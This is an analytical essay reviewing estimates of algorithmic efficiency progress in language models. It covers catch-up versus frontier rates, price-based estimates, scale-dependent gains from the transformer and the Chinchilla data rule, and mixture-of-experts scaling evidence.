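The highest estimate comes from Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) summarises his analysis of models from 2023 to 2025.

Catch-up progress is the fall in the training compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Scher measured it using capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and compute estimates from Epoch AI. For each of several score thresholds, he fitted a line through the models that had reached the threshold with less compute than any earlier model. The slope is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that threshold.

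Twelve thresholds gave a slope, and the median was 1.21 orders of magnitude a year, or 16-fold. Scher's weighted average, which favoured the thresholds he trusted most, was 1.76 orders, or about 60-fold. His overall estimate for the following year, which took other studies into account, was 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

The individual slopes range from 2 times a year to about 30,000. The highest comes from a threshold that xAI's Grok 3 reached first. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less compute, and nobody thinks algorithms improved that much in a week. At the low end, three of the twelve slopes rest on two models each, released within two months of each other. Scher gave these slopes no weight in his average, but they count fully in the median.

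A critic objected that the results depended largely on Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Many people thought the developers of these models had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If such a model is the first to reach a threshold, any competent successor appears to show a large gain in efficiency. The critic expected the estimate to fall to about the level of earlier work if these models were excluded.

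Scher reran the analysis without them. The median stayed at 16-fold, but the weighted average fell from about 60-fold to 44-fold. The critic accepted that the original claim was wrong, but said it was a bad sign that removing what was essentially one model lowered the average so much. The critic also argued more generally that a reliable method would not give such scattered answers. Scher replied that he had little confidence in the exact number, but that even the low end of his results was mostly above 3-fold.

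Scher and the critic ended up with similar predictions. For the year to September 2026, Scher predicted that the compute needed to match one of DeepSeek's models would fall 20-fold, and the critic predicted a fall of about 13-fold. The critic agreed that an estimate of 3 times a year was too low for catch-up progress, but argued that benchmark scores exaggerate this progress.

Scher's answer to the objection about Grok and Llama is convincing, but the analysis has a related weakness at the lower thresholds. GPT-4 is the first model in the data to pass a score of 5. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 8.3, but it is missing from the data because Epoch AI had no compute estimate for it. If GPT-3.5 Turbo used less compute than GPT-4, the line for that threshold starts too high and falls too steeply.

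### The estimates side by side

In February 2026 Ho reviewed most of this work in Epoch AI's newsletter. His own best guess was that progress is around 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, counting all training compute, including post-training. He added that his guess might change from day to day.

| Estimate | Data end | Factor per year | Interval or range | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
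| 2024 study, revised | 2023 | 3 | 1.5–64 | 0.48 (0.18–1.8) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 2025 | 3.5 | 1.9–37 (95%) | 0.55 (0.29–1.6) |
| Mertens and colleagues, converted to a yearly rate | March 2025 | about 3.5 | none given | 0.54 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, main method | November 2025 | 6 | 1–50 (across families) | 0.77 (0–1.7) |
| The same, k from all models | November 2025 | 2.7 | 1.1–6.5 (95%) | 0.43 (0.04–0.81) |
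| The same, capability bands | November 2025 | 10 | 2–400 (across bands) | 1.0 (0.3–2.6) |
| The same, single regression | November 2025 | 20 | 7–40 (95%) | 1.3 (0.85–1.6) |
| Scher, median | September 2025 | 16 | 2–30,000 (across thresholds) | 1.2 (0.3–4.5) |
| Scher, weighted average | September 2025 | about 60 | none given | 1.8 |
| Scher, overall judgement | n/a | 20 | 2–200 (80%) | 1.3 (0.3–2.3) |
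| Ho, overall judgement | n/a | 10 | 2–50 (80%) | 1.0 (0.3–1.7) |

The rows are not independent. Ho was first author of two studies, several estimates use Epoch AI's figures for training compute, and two rely on the Llama 3.1 family. The two overall judgements draw on the other rows, so they add no new data.

### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates differ partly because they hold different things fixed. If post-training has improved quickly, a rate based on benchmark scores should be higher than one based on pre-training loss. The benchmark-based rate may also be too high, because public compute figures mostly leave out post-training. If a model gains ten points from reinforcement learning, the estimate includes those points but often omits the compute used to produce them.

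The estimates also depend on what counts as an algorithm. Most of them include better training data. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach held data and model size fixed and found progress of only around 1.6 times a year.

A larger difference is between catching up to the frontier and advancing it. Forecasts such as Aschenbrenner's depend on how much algorithmic progress will improve the best models. Nobody measures that directly, because it would mean spending a vast sum to train a huge model with outdated methods. Catch-up progress is much easier to measure, since it only requires a record of which models reached a given score and how much compute they used.

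Catching up to the frontier is probably faster than advancing it. A follower knows that the goal is reachable, may know roughly how the leader reached it, and can train on data produced by the leader's model. But if extra compute brings sharply diminishing returns at the frontier, matching the gains from better algorithms would take a great deal of compute, so frontier progress measured in compute could also be fast.

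Mertens and colleagues found that the smallest model from a major developer that could score 15% on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for guessing, needed 50 times less compute by the end of their data than at the start. When smaller developers were included, the compute needed fell almost 8,000-fold. At the frontier, by contrast, they attributed 80–90% of performance to training compute. The best model's compute grew about 5,000-fold between the first period and the last, enough by itself to account for the entire improvement in the top score.

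Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, partly explains the speed of catching up. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of an earlier language model, BERT, with about 3% of its training compute. Training the second model took less compute only because someone had already trained the first, so the example doesn't show that a developer could have reached a new level of capability with 3% of the compute.

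The main *Rosetta Stone* estimate, 6 times a year, excludes distilled models, but including them lowers it only to 5. However, laboratories often don't disclose distillation, so some distilled models probably remain in the data. Ho, Denain and colleagues thought that even frontier models such as OpenAI's o3 might have learned partly from larger ones.

Uncertainty about training compute affects all the benchmark-based estimates, because leading laboratories rarely publish it and researchers have to infer it from hardware, spending or reported model sizes. Mertens and colleagues relied on an outside website's rough estimates for 16 models, including large proprietary ones. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave rates of around 200 times a year, until he found that a few database entries were wrong. His method is especially vulnerable to such errors because it selects the models with the lowest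 listed compute, which are often those whose compute is underestimated.

If the databases instead overstate the compute used to train recent models, those models are more efficient than they appear, and the estimates understate recent progress.

Developers may also train their models to do well on particular tests, which raises scores without an equal gain in general ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues checked for this by comparing benchmarks on which major laboratories had reported results with benchmarks on which they had not. Measured capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, about a fifth of a year's progress at the frontier, but the difference was not statistically significant. This suggests that training to the test accounts for only a small part of the measured rate. This comparison would not detect a general drift toward tasks that are easy to score, since both groups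 of benchmarks consist of such tasks.

### Why falling prices don't confirm the old figure

A more recent estimate of about 3 times a year should not be counted as confirmation of the earlier rate. It comes from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), which measured how fast the price of running a model falls for a given benchmark score. The paper multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the price per token, using prices from April 2024 to October 2025. Among the models with the best performance for their price, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

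Some of this came from competition between sellers and some from cheaper hardware. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, whose prices should stay close to costs because anyone can download and run them. They then divided by the improvement in hardware, about 1.3 times a year. They interpreted the remainder, about 3 times a year, as algorithmic progress.

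But this is progress in running models, which can be quite different from progress in training them. Training compute depends on both the size of the model and the amount of training text, while the cost of each token the model generates depends mainly on its size. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens and one with 25 billion parameters trained on 8 trillion both take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues predicts almost the same loss for both. The smaller one costs about a quarter as much to run, so a developer who switches to it cuts the price fourfold without any gain in training efficiency.

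Training compute and the cost of running a model can move in opposite directions. Scher compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B with its Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months later. The newer model did better on the benchmarks with about a tenth of the training compute, but it cost more to run on them because it used many more tokens to reach its answers.

There is also wide variation behind the figure of 3. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, prices across all models fell by a factor of 1.7 a year at the lowest level of performance and 31 at the highest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75 for the algorithmic part on this test, and treats it as a separate quantity from the 2024 study's rate for training. The match between the two central numbers is therefore weak evidence that either is correct.

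### How far the newer numbers replace the old one

No newer estimate directly replaces the 2024 estimate for pre-training loss. The newer benchmark results can't show whether pre-training methods alone are still improving by a factor of 3 a year, because a faster overall rate could come entirely from post-training.

For catch-up progress, 3 times a year is probably too low. The methods that track the least compute needed for a given capability have medians of 10 and 16 times a year, and even Scher's critic expected about 13. About one order of magnitude a year, with a wide range on either side, is a better starting point for estimating how soon a smaller developer could match today's best models.

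The case for raising the frontier rate is weaker. *Rosetta Stone* gives a main estimate of a factor of 6 a year, and Whitfill and colleagues and Mertens and colleagues both estimate about 3.5. These results fit a central value between 0.5 and 0.8 orders of magnitude a year, but the intervals are too wide to exclude 0.3 or 1.5. Ho guessed a factor of 10, partly because he tried to allow for post-training gains that the published studies capture poorly.

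A forecaster who adopts one of the newer estimates also has to change the rest of the calculation. Aschenbrenner added "unhobbling" to a rate that covered only pre-training. The benchmark-based rates already include some of the gains from post-training, so adding the full effect of unhobbling would count those gains twice.

The newer estimates are also becoming stale. None of their data extend past November 2025, so they don't reflect the sharp fall in OpenAI's pre-training loss that began in early 2026.

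## Gains that grow with training compute

Efficiency gains of several times a year are hard to reconcile with how little the design of language models has changed. As Ho pointed out in Epoch AI's newsletter, GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency had grown tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet both models are transformers. One possible explanation is that a few older inventions became more valuable as training runs grew, so measured efficiency kept rising without many new ideas.

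### How one invention can look like steady progress

The exponents in the scaling laws of the old and new methods determine whether a gain is scale-invariant (the same at every level of training compute) or scale-dependent.

Reducible loss is the part of a model's loss above the minimum, E. Suppose it falls as a power of training compute C:

old method: a · C^(−α)

new method: b · C^(−β)

To match a model trained by the new method with compute C, the old method needs some larger amount, C′, for which a · C′^(−α) = b · C^(−β). Solving for C′ and dividing by C gives the compute-equivalent gain:

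gain = C′/C = (a/b)^(1/α) · C^(β/α − 1)

If the two exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is constant. If β is greater than α, the gain keeps growing with compute as long as both laws hold. If C instead stands for the old method's compute, the gain grows as C^(1 − α/β). The first form suits the historical record because the record lists the compute of the newer models.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates the exponents as α = 0.067 for the LSTM (long short-term memory), the standard recurrent network before the transformer, and β = 0.089 for a transformer close to the original 2017 design. The gain then grows as C to the power 0.33, so ten times the compute roughly doubles it. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, which multiplies the gain by about 1.6 each year.

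Suppose a company adopts the transformer once and afterwards only enlarges its training runs. The fitted curves give these results:

| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Gain over the LSTM | Apparent progress in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁰ | 280 | n/a |
| 1 | 4.1 × 10²⁰ | 450 | 59% |
| 2 | 1.7 × 10²¹ | 710 | 59% |
| 3 | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 1,140 | 59% |
| 4 | 6.9 × 10²¹ (no growth) | 1,140 | none |

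The company discovers nothing after year 0, but its measured efficiency rises by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year until its compute stops growing.

Byrnes (2026) used a similar example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* to argue that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact of how Ho and colleagues measured it. This is slightly overstated, because the company in the table does need 1,140 times less compute than it would with an LSTM. The mistake is to project the 59% into years when compute may grow more slowly.

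### An earlier version of the distinction

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) had proposed the distinction six months earlier in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, using the terms compute-dependent and compute-independent. They wanted to know whether restrictions on chips could stop AI progress. From published results, they classed the transformer, mixture of experts and two more efficient forms of attention as compute-dependent. Attention is the mechanism a transformer uses to weigh the other tokens in a passage. They classed layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, and rotary encoding, which represents each token's position, as compute-independent.

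In a small copy of GPT-2 trained with about 50 million parameters, multi-query attention and sparse attention had gains of 0.67 and 0.52. A gain below 1 means that the method wasted compute. In a copy with about 110 million parameters, the gains were 0.93 and 0.96, close to neutral.

This is weak evidence for a trend, since the larger model is only about twice the size of the smaller one. The larger models with these attention methods also finished with lower losses than the baseline, which is hard to reconcile with gains below 1. The gains from the supposedly compute-independent methods weren't constant either. Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention (a faster way of running attention on a chip) together gave a gain of 3.5 in the smaller model and only 1.8 in the larger one.

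### Testing the components one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues began with ablation experiments, in which a researcher removes or reverts one component and measures how much worse the model becomes. They trained variants of a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters on web text and compared how much compute each needed to reach a loss of 5.3. They chose that level because it was the lowest that every variant reached.

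| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Training with the AdamW optimiser instead of stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation, the function applied inside each layer | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of layer normalisation, instead of the original | 1.09 |
| Newer schedules for lowering the learning rate | under 1.05 |

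Together, these gains came to less than their product, although researchers usually assume that such gains multiply, so that a twofold and a threefold improvement together save a factor of six. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" transformer by reverting the activation, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule together. The product of the separate estimates implied that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured gain was 1.33. For the whole move from the LSTM to the modern transformer, the product was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9.

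They suggest this is because components work best with others from the same period. A modern car with a Model T engine would perform worse than a Model T, so an engineer who measured the loss from swapping engines would give the modern engine too much credit. Similarly, the Adam optimiser clearly helps transformers, but most of the best LSTMs used other optimisers.

The size of the shortfall depends on how the gain is calculated. The factor of 1.33 comes from scaling curves fitted to models of several sizes. Comparing individual training runs gives 2.7, much closer to the predicted 3.55, and puts the gain over the LSTM at 5.9. On either calculation, the refinements tested give far less than a gain of several thousand at this scale.

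### LSTMs and transformers at increasing scale

The team then trained transformers with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to about 20 million. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design and gave every model 40 tokens per parameter. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors. To obtain the exponents, they subtracted an estimated minimum loss of 1.9 and fitted a line through the best results at each level of compute above 10¹⁶ FLOP.

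The modern transformer had an exponent of 0.093, compared with 0.089 for the Retro transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Replacing the LSTM with a transformer therefore made the curve much steeper, while later refinements mostly shifted it. The modern transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and the fitted curves imply about 25 times less at a loss of 4.4.

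A plausible reason for the difference in slope is that an LSTM has to compress everything it has read into a memory of fixed size, while a transformer can refer back to each earlier token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did but fell behind on later ones. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018) found that LSTM language models made effective use of only about 200 tokens of preceding text.

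Gundlach and colleagues used passages of 128 tokens, which fit within that span. This gave the transformer little chance to benefit from long passages, so the experiment may understate its advantage. But they also trained the LSTM in segments of 32 tokens, which limits how far back it can learn connections and could exaggerate the transformer's advantage.

Recurrent networks in general do not share the older LSTM's weakness. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) trained 672 models to compare transformers with xLSTM, a redesigned recurrent network. With the same data and training recipe, xLSTM reached a lower loss for the same compute across the range from about 3 × 10¹⁸ to 8 × 10²² FLOP. A transformer that looks hundreds of times as efficient as a 2012 LSTM therefore has no advantage in training compute over xLSTM.

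### Correcting the split between model size and data

The second scale-dependent change corrected the rule for dividing a fixed budget between a larger model and more training text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73 and the best amount of data as compute to the power 0.27. With ten times as much compute, a developer following this rule would make the model about five times as large but use only about twice as much text.

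Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and found that model size and training data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for a tenfold increase in compute. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on four times as much text as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher and did better on a wide range of tests. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a re-examination of the Hoffmann results, reports that other groups have since replicated the finding that size and data should grow roughly equally.

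The Kaplan exponent was wrong largely because of the sizes of the models used to measure it and the way their parameters were counted. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) simulated models that follow the Chinchilla law, at the sizes Kaplan and colleagues had used. Like Kaplan and colleagues, they left out the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers the network can process. The simulation produced an exponent close to Kaplan's 0.73.

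To calculate the effect of the mistake, Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the Chinchilla law gives the true loss and compared a model sized by the Kaplan rule with the best model for the same compute. At 10²² FLOP, the Kaplan rule gives about 41 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens, while the version of the Chinchilla law they used gives about 5 billion parameters and 320 billion tokens. Their formula gives the following gains from switching to the corrected rule.

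| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from the correction |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2.6 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.1 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 |
| 10²² | 3.4 |
| 10²³ | 7.3 |
| 10²⁴ | 18 |

The two rules give nearly the same results between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP and diverge above that range. Byrnes suggests that the error lasted until 2022 partly because it made little difference until training runs became very large, and checking the rule at that scale was expensive.

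The calculation probably overstates the historical gain, because developers didn't follow the Kaplan rule exactly. With GPT-3's compute, a model that followed the rule would have had about 510 billion parameters and trained on about 100 billion tokens. OpenAI used 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion tokens. By the same Chinchilla law, correcting GPT-3's design would have cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3, compared with 11 for a model that followed the Kaplan rule.

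### Rebuilding the gain from 2012 to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues used these results to estimate how much efficiency should have improved between a 2012 LSTM and a 2023 transformer. They extended the fitted curves to the training compute of a typical notable model in 2023, slightly above 10²² FLOP. The estimated total gain was a factor of 3,360. The move from the LSTM to the transformer contributed a factor of 352, the corrected data rule 3.7 and everything else 2.6. The last factor includes mixture of experts, which they did not test themselves, so they took its gain of at most 2 from other papers.

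On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for about 72% of the total progress, the data correction for 16% and everything else for 12%. So nearly nine-tenths came from two changes whose value grew with compute.

These numbers come from the paper's current version, from November 2026. Much of the discussion of the paper, including Epoch AI's and Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), uses the first version, from 2025.

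| | First version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer's gain over the LSTM at a loss of 5.3 | 6.3 | 7.9 |
| Total gain, 2012–2023 | 6,930 | 3,360 |
| Part due to the transformer and the data correction | 2,700 | about 1,300 |
| Factor missing, compared with 22,000 | 3.2 | 6.5 |

The first version also gave a total of 21,400 for 2017 to 2025. This isn't directly comparable to the 22,000 that Ho and colleagues estimated, because it includes two more years of growth in compute. Byrnes was puzzled that the paper seemed to explain all of the earlier estimate while leaving out several known improvements, such as methods that make it practical to process long passages. The current version resolves this by leaving a factor of 6.5 for whatever the experiments missed, with better training data an obvious candidate.

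The missing factor may be even larger, because Gundlach and colleagues treat 22,000 as the gain from 2012 to 2023, but it covers only 2014 to 2023. If the compute needed halved every eight months, the gain over eleven years would be about 90,000. The reconstructed total of 3,360 is equivalent to an average gain of 2.1 times a year over eleven years, or 2.5 times a year over nine.

The total also depends on the compute chosen to represent 2023. GPT-3 used more than 20 times that amount in 2020. According to the fitted curves, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is nearly three times larger at GPT-3's scale.

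The reconstruction helps explain why Ho and colleagues estimated a less than tenfold gain for the transformer itself. Their equation used the same proportional advantage for transformers at every scale, so any additional gain at larger scale had to appear elsewhere in the estimates, possibly in the yearly rate of progress.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, used the first version's figures to estimate the efficiency gain with training compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The gain from 2017 to 2025 falls from a factor of 21,400 to 155, and the doubling time for efficiency lengthens from about 7 months to 13. Almost all of the remaining gain comes from replacing the LSTM, and without that change the doubling time would be far longer.

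### Why the rate depends on the reference algorithm

When a gain depends on scale, the same set of models can also have different rates of progress depending on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagined a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Measured against the LSTM, their efficiency grows by about 63% a year. Measured against a dense transformer, which passes every token through the whole network, it doesn't grow, because the researchers assumed that mixture of experts gives a twofold gain at every scale. Measured against a transformer sized by the Kaplan rule, it grows at a rate that changes with compute.

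All these calculations use the same models and losses. The 63% is correct as a measure of how much compute LSTMs would need, but nobody plans to train a frontier LSTM. A forecast depends on how much next year's methods will improve on today's at next year's scale, and a rate measured against an old method can stay high even when that improvement is zero.

The growth rate of zero depends on the assumption that the advantage of mixture of experts over dense transformers does not rise with compute, which may be wrong. Forethought cites two studies in which it does rise. One estimates a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. If either is right, progress measured against a dense transformer would also be positive while compute grows, and the scale-dependent share of past gains would be higher than Gundlach and colleagues estimated.

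The 2024 study also has this problem, although it uses no single reference algorithm. Its data run from LSTMs to transformers, so its trend includes the growing gap between the two designs.

### How far small experiments can support the result

The training runs in the reconstruction all used less than 10¹⁸ FLOP, but the result applies above 10²². Extrapolating over four or five orders of magnitude turns a small error in an exponent into a large error in the total gain. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM's exponent and the transformer's by 25% in either direction, while holding fixed the loss they had measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times, or 1.8 to 2.6 times a year over eleven years. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the progress in every case. If the measured loss is not held fixed, the range widens to between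 17 and 2.16 million times, but the resulting curves no longer fit the experiments.

Independent measurements suggest a smaller difference between the designs. In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021) trained both on speech recordings and found exponents of 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for transformers. LSTMs were better at small sizes, but transformers improved faster as size increased. With these exponents, compute growth of 4.1 times a year would produce apparent progress of 29% a year instead of 59%. Between 10¹⁶ and 10²² FLOP, the transformer's advantage would grow 12-fold instead of 93-fold. Speech is a different task with a different measure of loss, so these results are better evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with compute than of how much it grows.

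Translation offers a check at a larger scale. Sanderson and colleagues compared the first transformers with the best earlier systems and calculated gains of about 23-fold for a transformer trained with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and about 52-fold for one trained with 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The fitted curves of Gundlach and colleagues predict about 90-fold and 175-fold at those levels. The gains in translation also rise with compute, but they are smaller than the curves predict. The comparison is loose because not all of the earlier systems were LSTMs and one combined several models.

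Extrapolating from small models is risky. Kaplan and colleagues tested models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and their rule still failed at larger scale. The largest transformer in the LSTM comparison had 29 million parameters, and the smallest models had 1.6 million, nearly all of them embeddings. Gundlach and colleagues measured computation directly instead of estimating it from parameter counts, which avoids one source of error, but the slopes they found could still be specific to small models.

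Tuning is another concern, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time learning how to scale LSTMs. In the paper's own experiments, turning off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, lowered the loss of one LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. According to the LSTM's scaling law, the same reduction would otherwise take about eight times more compute, which is as large as the whole measured gap between the LSTM and the modern transformer at a loss of 5.3. If another such improvement exists and helps large LSTMs more than small ones, the difference in slope would shrink.

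The LSTMs also had only one layer. Gundlach and colleagues tried two layers and got worse results at every size they tested. But in the speech experiments, Droppo and Elibol found that the best wider LSTMs also had more layers, so a well-designed LSTM at 10²² FLOP would probably be much deeper than the ones used in the fit. Nobody has measured how such a network scales on modern training data, and few researchers have a reason to pay for the experiment.

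In both language and speech experiments, transformers improved faster with compute than older LSTMs, and no combination of refinements in the small-scale ablations was large enough to replace that effect. A substantial part of the measured rate of progress therefore probably depended on growing training runs. The estimate that this part was nearly nine-tenths is much less certain, because it excludes gains from better data and assumes that the fitted slopes hold far outside the range of the experiments.

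Scale-dependent gains also can't explain progress made without more compute. In February 2026, Ho observed in Epoch AI's newsletter that capabilities had improved over the previous year even though training compute had grown little. He thought better data was the more likely cause.

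## Whether past transitions can be expected to repeat

If a few inventions produced most of the efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023, the average rate of progress over those years may be a poor guide to the rate in later years.

1. Most of the measured gain came from two transitions: from LSTMs to transformers, and from the Kaplan rule for dividing compute between model size and data to the corrected one.
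2. The value of these transitions rose only because training compute grew.
3. Neither transition can happen again.
4. The past rate is therefore no guide to the future unless transitions of similar size follow.

The argument explains the past fairly well but is weaker as a forecast, partly because the field has probably made a third transition since.

### How much the two transitions explain

The 88% that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to the two transitions is a share of the 3,360-fold gain they could explain. On a logarithmic scale, the transitions make up 72% of the 2024 study's 22,000-fold gain, or 63% if that study's rate applies to all eleven years. They still account for most of the gain, provided the extrapolated curves are roughly right.

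Most of the gain came from the transformer, so the argument is largely about one event. When the same reconstruction uses the 2017 transformer as its reference instead of the LSTM, it gives only about a 9.5-fold gain by 2023, or 1.5 times (0.16 orders of magnitude) a year. This estimate leaves out better training data.

### How much growing compute added

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer was already about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM at 2017 levels of training compute. By 2023, the transformer and the corrected data rule together gave an efficiency gain of about 1,300 times. The data rule would have made little difference at 2017 scale, so larger training runs added the further factor of about 17. On a logarithmic scale, about three-fifths of the combined gain was a jump in 2017, and two-fifths came with later growth in compute.

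In Forethought's notes of August 2026, James Tillman used the first version of the Gundlach paper to compare progress under the historical growth in compute with progress at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP.

| 2017–2025 | Compute grows as it did | Compute stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Total efficiency gain | 21,400 | 155 |
| Doubling time | about 7 months | about 13 months |
| Factor per year | 3.5 | 1.9 |
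| OOMs per year | 0.54 | 0.27 |

Even the slower rate is higher than a forecaster could expect today, because it includes the one-time gain from replacing the LSTM. In the version Tillman used, that replacement raised efficiency 28-fold at 10¹⁷ FLOP and 91-fold at 2017 levels of compute, which were somewhat above 10¹⁸. Dividing out this gain leaves a factor of roughly 2 to 5 over eight years, so efficiency would have doubled only once every three to ten years.

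Tillman points out that the doubling time would differ at another level of compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold in total, less than the 32-fold improvement Moore's law would bring in a decade.

### What cannot happen twice

The corrected data rule can't produce further gains once a developer divides compute in the best way. But another design could replace the transformer and improve even faster with scale, so a transition of that kind could happen again.

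Two transitions are too few to show how often they happen. If transitions arrive at random, at a steady average rate, two in eleven years would imply about an even chance of at least one more in the next four. But the 95% interval for that rate corresponds to a chance of anywhere from 8% to 93%.

MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the paper, summarized it in a forum post, *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*. Commenters on the post drew different conclusions from this small sample. One argued that if two changes produced nearly all the progress, nobody can know what a third would do. Another thought the remaining improvements looked small enough to suggest that diminishing returns had already set in, but that conclusion depends on experiments that did not test better data.

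A broader search also found few transitions. Josephson reviewed the literature with Sanderson's team, and nearly all the compute-dependent advances they could find were the transformer and some of its derivatives (Josephson, 2025, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*).

### Mixture of experts as a third transition

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to only a few of many separate networks, called experts, so it can have many more parameters without using more compute per token. Gundlach and colleagues assumed at most a twofold gain, but two studies designed to measure how the gain changes with compute found much larger gains.

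Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained over 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group. They measured how many times more compute a dense transformer needs than a mixture-of-experts model to reach the same loss. This ratio was higher when the mixture-of-experts model used a smaller share of its experts for each token, and it grew with training compute. From runs of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, they predicted that a dense transformer would need more than 7 times as much compute to match a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10²² FLOP that uses about 3% of its experts for each token.

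They then tested the prediction at a larger scale. A mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them used for each token, reached a lower loss than a dense model with 6.1 billion. Both were trained on the same trillion tokens, so the dense model used about seven times as much compute. This is the best evidence that the gain is well above 2, although it comes from a single pair of models. A trillion tokens is also several times more than the optimum for a dense model of that size under the Hoffmann scaling law, so a dense model with a better balance of parameters and tokens might have narrowed the gap.

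Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* that a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute, and that the gain exceeds 40-fold beyond 10²⁵ FLOP. They ran over 100 experiments with models of up to 3.7 billion parameters, only a small fraction of which were active for each token. By a rough calculation, even their largest runs used less than 10²⁰ FLOP. For the 20-fold comparison, they also took the dense model's loss at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP from a fitted curve.

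| | Tian and colleagues | Krajewski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gain at 10²⁰ FLOP | about 4.5 | 20 |
| Gain at 10²² FLOP | 7 | about 26 |
| Gain at 10²⁵ FLOP | about 15 | 40 |
| Increase for ten times more compute | 26% | 15% |

Some of these values are calculated from Tian's published formula, and the 26 is interpolated between Krajewski's two figures. The studies' estimates differ by a factor of about four at 10²⁰ FLOP. Krajewski's models were sparser, but according to Tian's formula, the extra sparsity would raise the gain only to about 5.5.

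Clark and colleagues predicted in 2022 that dense models would overtake mixture-of-experts models above about a trillion parameters. Krajewski and colleagues attribute this prediction to experiments that trained every model on 130 billion tokens. That was too little data for the largest models, and short training hurts mixture-of-experts models more than dense ones. When Krajewski and colleagues chose the best amount of data for each model, the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grew with scale. The Kaplan rule was also wrong because it relied on experiments that didn't transfer to larger models, so there may be other serious errors of this kind still to correct.

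The same issue may explain some of the low estimates that Gundlach and colleagues relied on. A commenter in the MIT FutureTech discussion cited a 2025 paper in which using one-eighth of the experts gave a gain of about 3, and using one thirty-second gave about 6. To achieve these gains, the sparser models needed three and six times as many tokens per active parameter, respectively. A study that gives mixture-of-experts and dense models the same ratio of data to active parameters will therefore underestimate the benefit of mixture-of-experts. Tian and colleagues also found that, for a given budget, the best mixture-of-experts model is smaller than the best dense one and trains on more data.

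In both studies, however, the gain grows slowly with compute. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the advantage over dense models rises by 9–15% a year, compared with 59% for the transformer's advantage over the LSTM. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical analysis, describes conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constants in a scaling law and not its exponents. Under those conditions, the gain would hardly depend on compute.

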